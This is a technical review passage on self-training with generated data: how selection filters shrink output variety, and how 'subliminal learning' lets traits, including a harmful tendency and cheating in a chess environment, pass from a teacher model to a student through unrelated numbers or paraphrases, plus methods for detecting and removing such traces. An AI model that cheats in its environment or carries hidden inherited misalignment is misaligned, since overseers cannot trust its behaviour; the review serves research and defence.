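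In the theory, each round the model fits a normal distribution to a pool of all earlier data and generates candidates from it. The filter then adds a fixed share of the candidates to the pool, choosing those closest to a target point. Without a filter, keeping all earlier data holds the expected variance well above zero. With this filter, Qiao and colleagues prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though the original data stays in the pool.

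In one dimension, let $b$ be the variance of the kept values and $a$ the distance of their mean from the model's, with the model's own standard deviation as the unit. The batch added in round $t$ makes up $1/(t+1)$ of the pool, so the pool's variance $V_t$ changes by approximately

$$V_t\approx V_{t-1}\left(1-\frac{\psi}{t+1}\right),\qquad \psi=1-(b+a^2),$$

and falls roughly in proportion to $t^{-\psi}$. If the model is already centred on the target ($a=0$) and sampling noise is negligible, the formula gives:

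| Share of candidates kept | $\psi$ | Variance left after 10 rounds | Variance left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.86 | 14% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 0.97 | 10% | 1.2% |

Accumulation slows the loss but doesn't stop it, because the filter always keeps the same share of the output. A filter that keeps the best quarter removes the other three quarters however narrow the output becomes, while one that accepts everything within a fixed interval removes very little once the output fits inside it.

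The variance would vanish even if the target in the table were the true mean, because the filter favours closeness to a single point. A biased reference adds an error in the mean. The theorem therefore gives as much reason to be wary of scoring by closeness as of biased references, although the paper emphasises the bias.

The experiments ran for ten rounds with diffusion models on three sets of images. Each round, the filter added a quarter of the model's generated images to a growing pool, and the next model trained on a sample from that pool. Ten parties each held some of the real images, which served only as references. When the reference contained only airplanes and the filter kept the images closest to the reference's average features, the variety of classes fell rapidly.

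When the parties had similar mixtures of images, the standard selection methods reduced the damage. The table shows the results after ten rounds with a heavily skewed split. Lower FID is better, and higher recall means the output covers more of the variety in the real images.

| Selection method | FID, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 | FID, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 95 | 96 |
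| Closest to the reference's average | 116 | 0.35 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the reference's covariance | 115 | 0.47 | 131 | 92 |
| Closest to cluster centres in the generated images | 102 | 0.40 | 89 | 87 |
| One shared reference built from all parties | 85 | 0.57 | 69 | 75 |
| Combined scores from all parties | 71 | 0.58 | 65 | 69 |

Qiao and colleagues write that the standard methods did worse than random selection under the skewed split. In their table, the two methods that used a local reference did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but clustering had a better FID than random selection on all three datasets. On faces, every method beat random selection, probably because faces share so much structure that even a skewed reference is informative.

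The paper's proposals, in the last two rows, clearly did best. However, the first generator was trained on the full set of 50,000 images, because the skewed portions produced weak models. Institutions that can't combine their data couldn't start from such a generator. The pool also contained no real images, so the experiment doesn't show how much the proposals would add for an institution that kept training on its own records.

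### Selecting a set as a whole

Both proposals use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Each generated image gets a score for how much including it raises or lowers the Wasserstein distance from the reference. The parties exchange intermediate distributions instead of their images. This hides the raw data but doesn't guarantee privacy unless they add a formal method.

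For the shared reference, a server computes a distribution that is as close as possible, on average, to the data of all parties. It can use this reference again in later rounds. In the other version, every party $k$ has its own score $s_k(x)$ for each image, and the filter looks for the set $I$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_k \log\Bigl(1+\sum_{x\in I}s_k(x)\Bigr).$$

The logarithm makes a sample worth less when the set already contains many like it. Suppose the images chosen so far have a total score of 9 from one hospital and 0 from another. An image that scores 1 with the first hospital and 0 with the second adds $\log(11/10)=0.10$. An image that scores 0 with the first and only 0.5 with the second adds $\log(1.5)=0.41$, so the filter picks it instead. Choosing the remaining image that adds the most at each step guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible value.

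This is an example of selection for coverage. Clustering is a simpler one, which groups the generated samples and keeps some from every group. A developer can also set a quota for each category, as Yi and colleagues did when they kept the best 10% of each digit, or choose the set that is closest to a reference. The methods need different knowledge in advance:

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can miss |
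|---|---|---|
| Quotas | A list of categories, a target share for each, and a reliable classifier | Loss of variety within a category |
| Coverage | A measure of similarity between samples | Categories missing from the candidates |
| Distance from a reference | Representative real data and a measure of distance | Cases too rare to appear in the reference |

Selecting for coverage requires the least knowledge, but it also tends to keep wrong answers because they are often unlike the others, so it works best after a correctness check. A reference set can include categories that nobody thought to list, but it has to be large. If one in a thousand real examples is of a certain kind, a reference set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of that kind.

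The choice of distance also matters. A set in which half the values are −1 and half are +1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution, so a filter that matches only the mean and covariance can't distinguish them. FID has the same weakness because it compares only those two statistics.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait. They named this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. In the best-known experiment, they instructed a model from the GPT-4.1 family to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained another copy of the model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that this student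 model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A general tendency towards harmful behaviour also passed through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues ran a stricter test with ordinary language. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained a student model on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a control student trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had not received this instruction.

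The preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than in the control, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The differences for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the 3.6-point difference for owls was not statistically significant. Results were similar when the sentences contradicted the trait. When a teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. The control teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

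### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space (as summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

A simple version shows why the content of the data doesn't matter. Let $d$ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting ones, and let $J$ describe how the model's output on some input responds to small changes in its parameters. On that input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $Jd$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J d$. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional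 to

$$d^\top(\eta J^\top J d)=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0 .$$

This can't be negative for any input. If the student starts from different parameters, $d$ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument doesn't apply.

Experiments support this. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated instructions. The Nemotron model scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for a control, although direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%.

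*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) is one apparent exception. It used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan between model families. Gisler and colleagues note that this text still contained associations with the subject after filtering. A better filter might catch these associations, so this is a different problem from a trace that depends on shared parameters.

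The theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It covers a single small step and assumes that the student copies the teacher's exact output probabilities, whereas models usually train for many steps on sampled text. A small move towards the teacher also may not noticeably change the student's behaviour.

### How much can pass, and under what conditions

Dubiński and colleagues tested more complicated traits, always with a student that shared the teacher's starting model:

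| Trait | Training data from the teacher | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (original model) |
| Answering in French when the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% (prompts with male names) |
| Trying to cheat in a chess environment | 100,000 number sequences | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (original model) |

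In the chess experiment, students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone did not cause the cheating. Teachers can evidently pass on useful skills this way as well as faults.

The chess and French students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the text. With text alone, learning the French rule took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as with the probabilities, and its rate peaked at 17.0%. A student meant to learn an arbitrary mathematical function partly learned it from the probabilities but learned only the answer format from the text. This matters because many self-training loops train on text. Letter counting, however, did transfer through text.

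*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training small added matrices. The rank of these matrices determines how complex a change they can make to the model. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the parameters were trainable.

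The effect also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers about its favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. When the model was tested without a system prompt, the figure never exceeded 13.1%. When training and testing both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

These results weaken the case for a general danger but don't settle the question. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports transfer in a Llama model. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student increased transfer 1.3-fold in that model and 1.9-fold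 in Gemma. The effect therefore varies greatly with the setup, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

### Removing a trace that nobody can read

One approach looks for the parts of the data that carry the trait. Schrodi and colleagues compared number sequences from teachers with different favourite animals, always taking each teacher's most likely next token. The sequences differed at only a small share of tokens, which they named divergence tokens. When they excluded these tokens from training, most of the effect disappeared. The method requires other teachers for comparison, and a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for may not have them.

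In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to do without these teachers by using data attribution, which estimates from a model's gradients how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour. Their best method worked fairly consistently when ranking individual tokens, though usually less well than divergence tokens. Ranking whole samples worked well for some combinations of model and animal but not at all for others. They suggest that the signal is confined to a few tokens spread over many samples, so averaging over a sample hides it. If so, discarding whole samples would work poorly even if a filter could detect the signal. Attribution also requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, so the developer must already know what that behaviour is.

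Egan and colleagues remove that requirement by examining the trained models instead of the data. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and a separate copy of the starting model trains on each. The task-specific changes in the parameters vary from copy to copy, but a trait that the teacher puts into everything should change them all in much the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

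$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta .$$

Suppose a skill changes the parameters by 5 units on average with a variance of 4, and a trait changes them by 1 unit in an unrelated direction with a variance of 0.01. The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each part by its variance gives 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

In tests with animal preferences, removing this direction from a model trained on another task eliminated the preference without hurting performance on that task. Exaggerating the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would help a developer identify the trait. But the tests used only Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, and the teacher received the same instruction for every task. The method also always returns some direction, which may be one the developer wants to keep. In a self-training loop, a general improvement in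 reasoning could affect every dataset as consistently as an unwanted trait.

### What this implies for a self-training loop

The generator and the student in a self-training loop usually share a starting model, which is the main condition for subliminal learning. If each round continues from the current model, any trait is already in its parameters and doesn't need to pass through the data. The effect matters more when every round restarts from the original model, as in *Goedel-Prover*. Restarting discards the old parameters, but the training data might reintroduce some of the old model's faults. A perfect proof checker wouldn't prevent this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid and can't show why the model wrote that one instead of another valid proof.

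It is less clear that such a trait would grow. Each experiment covers only one generation, and the student usually shows less of the trait than its teacher. If each generation passed on the same fraction of the trait as in the French experiment, the rate would fall from 95.5% to 23.5%, then to about 6% and 1.4%. The trait would fade unless something else, such as a flawed reward, renewed it each round. If transfer were nearly complete, as it was for wolves under the ChatGPT prompt, the trait would fade much more slowly.

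The experiments also differ from ordinary training in ways that probably favour transfer. Researchers gave the teachers strong, deliberate traits, trained the students only on those teachers' output, and in most cases used LoRA. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how relevant their results are to production systems, where datasets are larger and more varied. They add that such data may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could strengthen transfer.

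Developers can still record which model generated each piece of data and test that model for unwanted behaviour, as Gisler and colleagues suggest. If the loop restarts each round, developers can also run a version of Gisler and colleagues' control. They would train one student on the current model's answers and another on the original model's answers to the same questions, with the same filter, and compare the students' behaviour on unrelated tasks. Some differences will be improvements, and the comparison can reveal only behaviour that the developers test, but it doesn't depend on finding the trace in the data.
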